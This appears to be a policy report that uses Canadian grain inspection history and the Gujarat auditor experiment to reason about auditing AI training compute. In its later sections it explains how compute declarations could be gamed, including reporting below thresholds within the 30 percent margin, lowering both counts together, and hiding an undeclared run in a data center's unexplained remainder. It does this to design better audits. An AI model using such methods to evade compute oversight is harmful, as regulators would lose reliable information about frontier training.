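The Commission allows no variation for grade, so the 82 percent were exact matches. The percentages imply that it lowered the grade in about nine assessments and raised it in three. Since payment follows the result, farmers in this group were more likely to lose money than gain it by asking for a second opinion on grade.

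Dockage errors are more surprising, because dockage is measured with authorized equipment and depends less on anyone's eye than grade does. The Commission accepts a difference of up to 0.2 percentage points, but the elevator's figure fell outside that range in nearly half of the assessments. About 26 of those 33 errors hurt the farmer, whereas random errors should fall more evenly on both sides.

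That is a good reason to look at the machines, but it doesn't prove that elevators overstate dockage in general. Farmers presumably ask for a check when they suspect a figure is too high, and these 31 farmers, some with several loads, may have dealt with only a few badly adjusted machines. The Commission says it has followed up with the companies about discrepancies and visited some elevators to review how they do the test.

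Even the accepted variation could add up if it always favoured the operator. An extra 0.2 percentage points of dockage is worth $24 on a 40-tonne load, but about $18,000 over the 30,600 tonnes in the earlier example. An operator that consistently erred in its own favour by that much would pass each of these comparisons and go undetected unless the Commission also checked the average error across many loads.

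Seventy-nine requests is also very few, given that a single cargo in the earlier example took 765 truckloads. Most farmers may be content with their grades. Others may not know about the service, or may not want to quarrel with a company they sell to every year. The figures don't show which explanation is right, so the small number of disputes is weak evidence that elevators grade accurately.

### Disagreements at a terminal

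When grain reaches a terminal, the operator must inspect it, or have an authorized third party do so if the sender asks. If the operator and sender disagree about the grade or dockage, either has five days to apply to the chief grain inspector for a decision. The operator must keep its samples for at least seven days. The chief inspector's decision applies to the whole parcel, and the Act bars any appeal to the courts.

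This finality makes sense in a trade where the grain has moved on and someone is waiting for payment. But the chief inspector works for the Commission and sits on both standards committees, so the person who helps choose the standard also makes the final decision on how to apply it. The office is independent of the buyer and seller, but when one of the Commission's own inspectors assigned the disputed grade, the appeal stays inside the agency.

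That kind of appeal is available for some official inspections, with a 15-day limit, but not for the grade assigned when grain leaves a terminal. Authorized private inspectors can check grain that one Canadian terminal sends to another, but according to the Canadian Grain Commission's *Authorized service providers for sampling, inspection or weighing of grain*, they may not inspect export grain on the Commission's behalf. The terminal operator may have less need to appeal, because it sees the results during loading and can change the blend. The foreign buyer can't do that and has to rely on a later complaint and the sample the Commission has kept.

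If the terminal operator doesn't inspect arriving grain, or ignores a request for a third party, the sender has 15 days to apply to the Commission under section 70.1. The Commission may then declare the grain to be of the highest grade for its kind and class, or order the operator to supply the same quantity of top-grade grain at the operator's own cost.

If the durum in the earlier example was really two grades below the top, and each step is worth $15 a tonne, the operator could owe an extra $900,000 on roughly 30,000 tonnes. The missing weight in that example was worth only $14,700. The default for weight also relies on a real record, while the default for grade can give the sender a grade that everyone knows is wrong. The default for grade works as a penalty, much larger than the Act's fines.

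The sender's application must include a sample, and the Government of Canada's regulations require the sender to have taken it while loading the railway car, before anyone could know that the terminal would fail to inspect. So only senders that sample routinely can use the rule. A similar default rule for compute would have the same difficulty, because anyone invoking it would need records from before the dispute began.

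### Changing the definitions

A grade can keep its name when its definition changes. In July 2026 the Canadian Grain Commission announced grading revisions in *Canadian grain grading changes for the 2026-2027 crop year* (2026). The most important concerned amber durum, which millers grind into semolina for pasta. The Commission's research had shown that darkened kernels do far less harm to semolina than kernels badly damaged by midge, an insect pest. It therefore changed the grading in November 2025, and the July revisions added that change to its Official Grain Grading Guide. The Commission says the change has already reduced unnecessary downgrading of farmers' deliveries.

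So the same truckload of darkened durum could have received one grade in October 2025 and a better one in December. The Canadian Grain Commission's *Full list of 2026-2027 crop year changes* (2026) includes a new grading factor for severely darkened kernels, a revised limit for one type of discolouration, and a new limit on the combined total of that discolouration and severe midge damage. Anyone who compares grades across years needs to know which edition of the guide applied. Similarly, anyone reporting a compute figure would need to state the counting rule behind it.

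Changes to the regulations take longer. For red lentils, the Commission wanted to change a table heading from "Contrasting Classes" to "Contrasting Colours", because new varieties had made the old distinction hard to apply. It took the idea to both standards committees in fall 2025 and to an advisory committee in February 2026, and both standards committees voted for it that spring. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Canada Grain Regulations (Miscellaneous Program)* (2026) shows that the Commission made the regulation on June 19, to take effect on August 1. Changing one word took most of a year, but the process gives farmers and exporters notice, and the durum change shows that the Commission can move faster through its guide.

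### Admitting a new instrument

The Commission may eventually use machines for some visual grading. In October 2024 it launched a framework for testing new technology, including systems that assess grain using digital images and machine learning. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada says these systems could be cheaper and less subjective than inspectors, but in 2025 described them as relatively early in development. It expected the first joint project to begin that fall. Several companies had already approached the Commission, particularly to have their products validated.

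Under the Canadian Grain Commission's *Technology review and adoption roadmap*, anyone may submit a technology proposal. A Technology Evaluation Committee scores it on a points system and rejects it if it fails the criteria. The Commission and the developer of an accepted project sign legal agreements before they work together. Even after a successful trial, the Commission also considers the grain sector's views before deciding whether to make the instrument official.

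The Canadian Grain Commission's *Submit a technology project proposal* asks for systems that grade by the factors already in the Official Grain Grading Guide. This keeps vendors from setting their own definitions of quality, but their machines will need retesting when the guide changes. It also doesn't settle what counts as a correct grade. If a camera and an inspector reach different results on whether wheat is "reasonably well matured", either could be wrong, and two inspectors might also disagree. A camera trained to match inspectors' grades before November 2025 would have learned to mark down darkened durum too heavily. Tests of the semolina could have exposed the error, but comparing the camera with more inspectors would not have.

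## What happened when inspection moved between public and private hands

Before Parliament amended the Canada Grain Act in 2012, government inspectors normally checked wheat when it arrived at a terminal elevator and again when it left. Terminal operators now do most of the checking on arrival themselves. The United States moved in the opposite direction in 1976, after inspectors at its export ports took bribes. Other things changed at the same time in both countries, so the clearest evidence about inspectors chosen and paid by the businesses they inspect comes from a field experiment on factories in India.

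### The terminal before 2012

Around 1900, prairie farmers often had only one buyer within reach of a wagon, and they accused the elevator companies of short weights, excessive dockage and unfairly low grades. A royal commission examined the complaints, and in 1900 Parliament passed the Manitoba Grain Act to regulate the trade. Farmers also suspected the terminals on Lake Superior of mixing poor wheat into better grades. The Canada Grain Act of 1912 put grain inspection and elevator regulation under a Board of Grain Commissioners, which later became the Canadian Grain Commission.

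A century later, the rules for terminals still reflected that distrust. In the Government of Canada's August 2005 text of the Act, section 70 required a terminal operator to have grain officially weighed on arrival and, unless an inspector had already graded it, officially inspected. The operator then removed the dockage stated on the inspection certificate. When the grain left, the operator had to have it officially weighed and inspected again. The Commission could make exceptions by regulation or order.

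Under those rules, the trainload of durum in the earlier example would have had an official weight on arrival. The sender and the terminal might still have argued about the missing 50 tonnes, but they would have started from a reading that neither company had taken unsupervised. The Commission would also have had official figures for all the grain that entered and left the terminal. To check the two against each other, it would only have needed to know how much was in the bins.

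### How a weigh-over worked

Under the 2005 text, a weigh-over meant inspecting and weighing each grade of grain separately. Operators of primary elevators did their own weigh-overs and sent the Commission a stock report. At terminals, the Commission did the weighing. It could schedule the work by date or by the volume of grain handled, so it could visit busy terminals more often than quiet ones.

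The result was a balance for each grade over the period since the previous weigh-over:

*overage = (grain shipped + closing stock) − (opening stock + grain received)*

A terminal had a shortage if its weigh-over total was below the stock it should have had, and an overage if the total was above it. If a terminal starts with 20,000 tonnes of one grade, receives 400,000 and ships 405,000, it should have 15,000 tonnes left. If the weigh-over total is 15,300, the overage is 300 tonnes, worth $90,000 at $300 a tonne.

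As with the stock check described earlier, the surplus could come from a low reading on arrival or a high one on departure. An inspector may also have overstated the dockage, in which case some of what the terminal cleaned out of the wheat was saleable. An overstatement of 0.1 percentage points on 400,000 tonnes would produce 400 tonnes of extra grain.

The Act limited how much of this surplus the operator could keep. The Commission set a maximum, which could not be less than one-sixteenth of one percent of the grain received between weigh-overs. If the Commission had set the lowest maximum allowed, the operator in the example would keep 250 tonnes on the 400,000 received and lose 50. The excess went to the Canadian Wheat Board if the Board had to market that grain, or to any other single agency that marketed it. Otherwise it went to the Commission, which disposed of it as the federal cabinet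 directed.

Taking away the surplus was a good way to discourage short weighing, because the Commission did not have to prove that anyone had cheated or work out which sender had lost. But the allowance weakened this deterrent. In the example, the operator kept the first 250 tonnes, worth $75,000, however the surplus arose. An operator could therefore short-weigh senders and keep the gain as long as the surplus stayed within the allowance, while a careful operator with an accurate scale got no such bonus.

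Keeping a separate balance for each grade was also important, because if a terminal shipped 300 tonnes of second-grade wheat as first-grade, its total stock would still balance. The first grade would show an overage of 300 tonnes and the second a shortage of 300. At a price difference of $15 a tonne, the switch would be worth $4,500. An honest disagreement between the inspectors who graded the wheat on arrival and on departure could produce the same pattern. The Act let the Commission allow for a shortage in one grade when it calculated the overage in another, which could be fair to the operator but could also excuse a switch.

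However, a weigh-over could not detect an error that changed every measurement by the same proportion. If the scales for incoming grain, outgoing grain and stock all read 0.1 percent low, the books would still balance. The senders would receive credit for too little wheat, and the buyers would get slightly more than they paid for.

### The end of routine checks on arrival

The federal government spent several years trying to change these rules. In 2006, the consulting firm COMPAS reviewed the Commission for the government and recommended making inspection on arrival optional. In December 2007, the government introduced *Bill C-39* (House of Commons of Canada, 2007) to amend the Act, but it did not become law. A bill with the same title followed in February 2009 and had reached second reading in the House of Commons by October, the last stage recorded in myparliament.ca's *Bill C-13*.

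The main argument for the change was that much of the grain reaching terminals came from primary elevators owned by the same company as the terminal. No payment depended on the official weight of that grain, and it would be officially checked again before export. This argument is reasonable for payment, but it is weaker if the purpose is to keep an independent record of the terminal's stock, because that record needs figures for all the grain that arrives, including the company's own.

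Some senders are farmers, who can apply to the Commission for a railway car, load it themselves and ship directly to a terminal, bypassing the primary elevator. A farmer who fills a 90-tonne car has $27,000 of wheat in it at the example price of $300 a tonne. If the terminal grades it one step too low, the farmer loses $1,350, and may be a thousand kilometres away when it happens. Routine official inspection gave that farmer the same protection as a large company, and the farmer didn't have to request it.

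Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-13* (2009), grain would have been weighed and inspected on arrival only if the sender requested it or the Commission required it. The bill addressed the conflict of interest by giving the sender more control. The sender could choose an outside grader, and the terminal would have to let that person in to watch the sampling and grade the grain. The sender could also choose someone to observe the weighing. The operator would still take the sample, in a manner authorized by the Commission, so the sender's grader could not select the best-looking wheat.

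The Jobs and Growth Act, 2012, a large budget bill, finally ended routine official inspection and weighing on arrival and the Commission's periodic weigh-overs at terminals. The current law is stricter than the 2009 bill about when grain must be checked, but gives the sender less say over who checks it.

| Rules for grain arriving at a terminal | Is a check compulsory? | Who normally does it? | Who chooses an outside checker? |
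|---|---|---|---|
| Act as of 2005 | Yes, subject to exceptions | Official inspectors; official weighing | Not applicable |
| Bill C-13 (2009) | Only if the sender asks or the Commission requires it | The operator | The sender |
| Current Act | Yes | The operator | The operator, from those the Commission has authorized |

Under the current Act, a private checker has a reason to please the operator. The 2009 bill would have given the grader a reason to please the sender instead. That bias could be just as large, although either side could have taken a disagreement to the chief grain inspector. Parliament could have avoided both problems by having the Commission assign the checker, but neither the bill nor the Act does this for an ordinary request.

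The loss of routine weigh-overs may be the more important change. The Commission now needs reasonable grounds to order a stock check, and weigh-overs used to be one way of finding them. If an operator's scale reads slightly low on every arriving train, the operator may never do anything suspicious, and each sender may blame the shortfall on leaks. A weigh-over could have exposed the problem by adding up the whole terminal's account.

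In August 2012, a few months before the amendments passed, the Canadian Wheat Board lost its monopoly over western wheat and barley sold for export and for human consumption in Canada. The Board had been a large customer of the terminals without owning most of them, so it had a commercial reason to care about their weights and grades. Private companies took over that business, and more of the grain stayed within one company all the way to the ship. The 2013 prairie harvest was the largest on record at the time and overwhelmed the railways. These events make it hard to separate out the effects of the amendments by comparing complaints, costs or staffing before and after they passed.

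The Canadian change is therefore good evidence that a large export system can keep running without routine official checks on arrival. But it provides little evidence of whether the weights and grades recorded on arrival remained as accurate, because the government stopped collecting the official readings that would have shown this.

### The dispute over export inspection

The official check on grain leaving for export remained compulsory, and grain companies and farm groups still disagree about whether it should be. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada held consultations on the Act in 2021 and published a summary that August. In 2025 the department was still analysing the issues and developing advice, and gave the timeline for reform only as "long term."

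The Western Grain Elevator Association, which represents the large grain companies, wants exporters to be able to use private inspectors. Many foreign buyers already hire a private company to inspect their cargoes, so an exporter can pay for two inspections of the same wheat. The Western Canadian Wheat Growers Association, a farm group that favours lighter regulation, has also argued against compulsory inspection by the Commission. It worries that exporters recover the fees by paying farmers less. Shipments to the United States are already exempt from compulsory inspection, and that trade continues.

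The National Farmers Union wants to keep the official check because it sees the Commission as protecting farmers and the reputation of Canadian grain. It does not trust companies to do the Commission's job if they depend on exporters for business. A buyer's own inspector gives that buyer some protection but has no duty to protect the next buyer.

At an invented fee of $1.50 a tonne for official inspection and weighing, the exporter of the 30,000-tonne durum cargo would pay $45,000, or half of one percent of the cargo's value. An error of one grade step would change that value by $450,000. If a private inspection cost $0.50 a tonne, the official one would need to prevent one such error in every 15 cargoes to justify the extra $30,000 on this basis alone, which seems a high rate of error for a competent private inspector. But the calculation leaves out what a bad cargo might cost other Canadian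 exporters if the buyer blamed Canadian wheat in general. This shared reputation is the best reason to make the check compulsory, because an exporter that damages it bears only part of the loss.

The exemption for American shipments doesn't settle the question, because much of that grain travels by land to a buyer who can inspect it on arrival and reject it fairly cheaply. Sending back a ship that has crossed an ocean is much harder. A fairer test would compare the number of complaints, repeat samples and price reductions for officially and privately inspected cargoes of the same grain going to the same distant customers.

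The Commission's funding also affects the dispute. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada argues that because most of the money comes from fees, any savings from reform would go to the sector. The savings would first reach the companies that pay the fees. Farmers would benefit only to the extent that competition forced those companies to offer better prices, as with the end of the shrinkage allowance.

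Fees for export inspection and weighing bring in much of the Commission's revenue, so it has a financial interest in keeping both compulsory. This income depends on how much grain leaves the country, and large exports after 2013 left the Commission with a surplus of more than $100 million by 2017. Exporters had good reason to complain that they had been overcharged, even if the inspections were worth having.

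Making the official check optional could cause the opposite problem. Suppose inspection costs $60 million a year for 40 million tonnes, or $1.50 a tonne, and half of that pays for laboratories, standards and other items that cost the same at any volume. If private inspectors take half the cargoes, the Commission still has $30 million in fixed costs and $15 million in variable costs, so it must charge $2.25 a tonne. More exporters would then leave. The government could pay the fixed costs from taxes, but it would have to decide that before opening the market.

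Both sides therefore have money at stake, and so does the Commission. An evaluation by the Commission's own audit and evaluation unit, which Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada describes as independent, found significant evidence that the licensing and security program is still needed. That program protects farmers when a company fails to pay, so the finding doesn't help decide whether a private company could grade a cargo just as accurately.

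The most recent attempt at a full rewrite, *Bill C-48* (House of Commons of Canada, 2014), did not pass. It would have created a compensation fund for farmers and allowed administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a criminal prosecution. It would also have extended farmers' right to a binding grade to deliveries at process elevators, grain dealers and elevators that load containers. The Commission would have acted "in the interests of Canadians and grain producers", a broader duty than its current one to producers. The 2009 bill had proposed to abolish the Commission's power to demand security. The two bills' very different approaches to protecting farmers against unpaid deliveries may help explain why reform has been so difficult even though most of the sector says it wants some.

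The government introduced a newer bill with a narrower aim, Bill S-7 (the Cutting Red Tape for All Canadians Act), on 7 October 2026, and it was at second reading in the Senate later that month (Parliament of Canada, *LEGISinfo*). It would change 31 existing laws. *Ottawa's new omnibus bill could cut red tape for Saskatchewan farmers* (Heppner, 2026) reports that about a third of its measures concern agriculture and food. They include simpler paperwork for farmers' cash advances and approval of new seed, feed and fertilizer based on data from trusted foreign regulators. Those measures would not change the rules for export inspection.

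### Bribery at American ports

Before 1976, the US Department of Agriculture set grain grades and licensed inspectors, but most of the inspectors worked for state agencies, private companies or local boards of trade. Grain companies could belong to the boards whose employees inspected their cargoes. Federal law required inspection of export grain sold by grade. The department supervised the inspectors but did not run a comparable national system for weighing.

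In the mid-1970s, federal investigators found widespread corruption, especially at ports around New Orleans. Inspectors had taken bribes to pass ships' holds that were unfit to carry grain and to certify grain as better than it was. Elevator employees had also loaded less grain than the documents stated. Prosecutors charged inspectors and grain companies, and many pleaded guilty or did not contest the charges.

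In *Assessment of the National Grain Inspection System* (1976), the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found serious weaknesses beyond the criminal cases, including conflicts of interest, inadequate federal supervision and dissatisfaction among foreign buyers with the quality and weight of American grain. It recommended an essentially all-federal inspection system.

The United States Grain Standards Act of 1976 created the Federal Grain Inspection Service within the Department of Agriculture. The law barred private agencies from inspecting grain at export ports, where only the new service, or a state agency acting for it, could do the work. It also brought export weighing into the official system. Away from the ports, private agencies could continue inspecting grain if they had federal approval and followed rules against conflicts of interest.

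These cases show that a licence and a supervisor are not enough to keep private inspectors honest when a false certificate is valuable. They don't show how common fraud was among all inspectors, because investigators went where they had evidence of it. Nor do they prove that a government salary prevents bribery, since a public inspector can also take money for passing a dirty ship. But the employers' interests differ. A private agency may lose its client if it reports too many bad cargoes, while the federal service won't as long as exporters cannot go elsewhere.

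Foreign buyers continued to complain about the quality of American grain under public inspection in the 1980s, partly because the grades themselves allowed more broken kernels and foreign material than some of them wanted. Honest inspection could not solve that problem, because inspectors only certified that a cargo met the grade. Congress responded with another law, the Grain Quality Improvement Act of 1986.

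A public monopoly on inspection can also stop trade. In July 2014, during a labour dispute at a terminal in Vancouver, Washington, the state withdrew its grain inspectors because it had stopped providing police escorts through the picket line. The federal service declined to send its own inspectors, citing their safety. The terminal could not export grain that required inspection until the dispute ended in August. Congress later required states to give notice before interrupting inspections. A private competitor might have kept exports going, although its staff would have faced the same picket line.

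### The Gujarat experiment

The grain cases can't isolate the effect of who chooses and pays the inspector, because law, staff and markets changed together. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan isolated it, or came close, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The regulator required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to it. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as in much of the world's auditing.

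The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years, while the rest kept the old one. In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements (called back-checks). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

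Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Back-checks put the true figure at 59 percent, which means that auditors missed violations in at least 52 of every 100 factories. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading could differ from a back-check a few weeks later. But honest differences would fall on both sides of the limit, so they would not explain this clustering in the narrow range where a factory passes without looking suspiciously clean.

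Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the factories in the new one. They could measure accurately when they had a reason to, so a lack of skill or good equipment was not the main problem.

The factories responded as well, cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that puts different pollutants on one scale. A standard deviation is the typical spread of readings between factories, so the average cut was modest. The factories that polluted most made the largest cuts, since they had the most to fear from an accurate report. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015.

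The experiment's main limitation for the grain dispute is that it changed three things at once, and the results can't show how much each contributed. Each factory in the new system had a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid from a central fund and whose work might be checked. If the checks produced most of the improvement, Canada's authorized third parties might be reliable even though terminals choose them, provided the Commission repeated enough of their measurements. But repeated measurements alone would be a poor substitute for random assignment if that mattered most.

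Conditions in Gujarat may also have been unusually bad. Auditors competed on price, some charged less than a proper set of measurements would cost, and the regulator seldom penalized them for false reports. A large international grain inspection company has more to lose if a buyer exposes a false certificate, and that buyer may be its next client. The experiment is strong evidence that payment by the inspected party can corrupt measurement almost completely, but grain terminals would not necessarily see the same 80 percent improvement.

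*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports a related experiment in Gujarat in which roughly doubling the rate of government inspections did little to reduce average pollution. The regulator was already using what it knew to visit many of the worst polluters, and the extra visits went largely to factories where there was less to find. This is a reason for the Commission to keep its power to investigate on suspicion alongside any random checks.

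The back-checks worked because a chimney smoking during the audit would probably still be smoking when the second team arrived. A developer that hired its own compute auditor would recreate the old Gujarat system, and a second team arriving after the training run could check only records.

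## Counting training compute and balancing a data center's account

An auditor who arrives after a training run has to work out the number of operations from the model, the chips and the developer's records. One of the two main methods starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and the other starts from the number of chips and how long they ran. Comparing the two counts is a little like comparing a grain sender's weight with the terminal's, except that the figures for both counts usually come from the same company.

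### The two formulas

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each of them, so the total is roughly six per parameter per token:

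*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

This formula suits a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many models send each token through only some of their parts, a design called a mixture of experts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting only the parameters active for each token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 100 billion for each token, counting them all would overstate its compute tenfold.

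The hardware formula requires no knowledge of the model's design:

*training compute = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilization*

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations per second it could perform in theory. Utilization is the share of that rate the chip achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 percent for training language models. Chips fall short of their peak rate largely because they spend time waiting for data from memory or results from other steps.

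The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a choice of two formulas for counting training compute under the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Llama 3.1 405B, counted twice

Meta published enough figures about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024, to try both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta reports.

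For the hardware count, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with Meta's training figures for the whole model family, gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, lists the chip's peak rate as 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At that rate, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in those hours. Meta reports utilization of 38 to 43 percent, depending on how it arranged the work.

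| Method | FLOP | Above the simple model count |
|---|---|---|
| Model, simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 | – |
| Model, detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10^25 | 7% |
| Hardware, 38% utilization | 4.2 × 10^25 | 10% |
| Hardware, 40% utilization | 4.4 × 10^25 | 16% |
| Hardware, 43% utilization | 4.7 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Hardware, 50% utilization | 5.5 × 10^25 | 45% |

At 40 percent utilization, the hardware count is 16 percent higher than the simple model count. Part of the gap exists because the simple formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with others in the same text. This work grows with the length of the text. For a text of 8,192 tokens, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations, 9 percent more than the simple formula.

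The rest of the gap probably comes from lost time. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and says useful training took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. If a tenth of the chip-hours produced nothing, the hardware count at 40 percent utilization falls to about 4.0 × 10^25, slightly below the detailed model count.

Utilization is the weakest figure in the hardware formula, and it also depends partly on the model count. NVIDIA calculates it by dividing the number of operations in a training step by the time taken, the number of chips and their peak rate. The number of operations comes from the model's design. An auditor who accepts the developer's figure is therefore partly repeating the model count, like a terminal adjusting its scale until it agrees with the sender's.

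The auditor could assume a utilization rate instead, but this is risky, as the last row of the table shows. The European Commission (2025) assumes 50 percent in its worked examples of the hardware method. For Llama 3.1 405B, that assumption gives a count 45 percent higher than the simple formula gives, even though Meta's figures are public and nobody has hidden anything.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that the counts differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both counts and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of the two counts multiplied together. For Llama 3.1 405B at 40 percent utilization, the mean is 4.1 × 10^25. They consider a difference of more than ten times implausibly large and would treat it as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. This check would catch a careless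 false report, but a developer that lowered both counts together would pass. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't detect a fraudulent report.

### Which operations count

Even with perfect records, someone has to decide which operations count toward the total. The grain trade has a similar problem with dockage, which is included in the truck's weight but not in what the farmer sells. For compute, these choices can change the total by far more than a few percent.

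Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they work faster with fewer bits. The H100's peak rate in an 8-bit format is 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice its 16-bit rate. The European Commission counts an operation the same in every format, so a developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits must declare twice as much compute if its chips stay equally busy for the same time. Erben and colleagues find this acceptable because, for the same number of operations, a more precise format produces only a marginally better model. The auditor still has to know the format, because applying the 8-bit peak to Llama's 16-bit run would double the hardware count.

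Chips also repeat some calculations during training to avoid storing the results. If a developer repeats the whole first pass through the model, training takes eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. The European Commission lets developers leave the repeated operations out of their declarations, so in this case a meter that counted every physical operation would read a third higher than an accurate declaration. Meta says it could train Llama on texts of 8,000 tokens without this repetition, so repetition probably explains little of the gap in the table.

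Failed runs don't count if they help the final model only through what people learn from them. The European Commission gives exploratory research as an example, and Erben and colleagues would also leave out discarded branches of development. This makes sense when measuring a model, since a developer also learns from other companies' failures and nobody would count those. But the failed run still used the chips, so an account of the data center needs an entry for it. An auditor would also want to confirm that the developer discarded the result. If the developer used it as the starting point for another model, the European Commission's rule on existing parameters would bring its compute back into the total.

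Synthetic data, training material that a model has produced, causes more disagreement. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, because it resembles any other dataset and an auditor would struggle to tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

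Suppose a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates 10 trillion tokens, and its developer trains a new model of the same size on the best 1 trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the data takes 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, while training takes only 2.4 × 10^24. Both count under the European Commission's rule, so the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. If the developer published the data, the total would fall to less than a quarter of that, even though the model would be the same.

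Reinforcement learning has the same structure. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Most of the computation can go into the attempts. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, a ratio of 540 to 1. They would count both, because the games depended on the state of the model at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer doesn't have to count the training of a separate model that scores the attempts.

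Some important training steps use almost no compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of training for Tülu 405B, which taught the model to prefer useful answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model, Llama 3.1 405B. The stage raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers need not track in detail minor techniques that add up to less than 20 percent of the total. That is sensible for deciding whether a model is above a threshold, but 20 percent of a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 6 × 10^25, enough to train Llama 3.1 405B again.

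A developer that fine-tunes its own model, training it further on a narrower set of examples, adds the extra compute to the total. A different company that modifies the model may take on a developer's legal duties. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify the model and still fall below the line.

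### A margin of 30 percent

The European Commission expects developers to estimate training compute, in their best judgment, to within 30 percent of the reported figure, and to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so it can honestly report a figure below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for a run that exceeded it.

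A 30 percent margin on the 30,000-tonne durum cargo in the earlier example would be 9,000 tonnes of wheat, worth $2.7 million. A scale that read 0.1 percent high would be wrong by 30 tonnes. No grain buyer, who pays by the tonne, would accept a 30 percent margin. A regulator can tolerate it more easily because it uses the compute estimate to decide which models deserve attention, and the thresholds under discussion are a factor of ten apart. Developers may also have to make the estimate before training is complete, when they can only project how long the chips will run.

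The margin becomes a problem when an auditor subtracts one of these estimates from another, as an account of a data center requires.

### Two balances

Rearranged to show losses, the weigh-over balance for an elevator is:

*opening stock + grain received = grain shipped + closing stock + losses*

Four of these quantities can go on a scale, and losses are whatever the equation needs to balance. The corresponding equation for a data center is:

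*capacity = declared training + declared inference + idle time + remainder*

The remainder is the capacity that the declarations don't account for. It could come from an undeclared training run, or from failed experiments, maintenance and bad bookkeeping.

Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second. In 90 days it has 216 million chip-hours available. The table divides those hours in an invented way, and its last column shows how much training they could support at 40 percent utilization.

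| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Share | Possible training at 40% utilization (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 120.0 | 55.6% | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Declared inference | 70.0 | 32.4% | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Idle time | 15.2 | 7.0% | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Remainder | 10.8 | 5.0% | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Capacity | 216.0 | 100% | 3.1 × 10^26 |

A remainder of 5 percent is enough for a training run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. It is about a sixth of 10^26, the threshold that a 2023 US executive order used and that Erben and colleagues recommend for Europe. To rule out an undeclared run at this site, the auditor would have to account for all but 3.2 percent of the capacity for a run of 10^25, or all but 32 percent for a run of 10^26.

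Those percentages apply only to this site and this period. A data center with 10,000 chips and the same 5 percent remainder could not reach either threshold in 90 days, while one with a million chips could pass both. The site in the table would accumulate 10^26 unexplained operations in about 19 months, so a slow training run could go undetected if the account restarts every quarter.

A grain terminal's account balanced much more closely. The old minimum overage allowance, one-sixteenth of one percent, would be 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP at this data center, about a fiftieth of the lower threshold. If anyone could balance a compute account that closely, it would be very difficult to hide a large training run in a known data center.

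The remainder is hard to measure because it is a small difference between large numbers. A 30 percent error in the figure for declared training would be 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the remainder. The idle entry is also larger than the remainder, so an auditor who accepts it without checking could miss a larger undeclared run than the one they were trying to rule out.

### Three ways to fill in the account

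Chip-hours are easier to count than operations. An electricity meter on each server's power supply can show when the server is active, and cloud companies already bill by the hour. But no one can tell from the hours alone whether a developer needed all the time it declared. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this, which they together call compute accounting.

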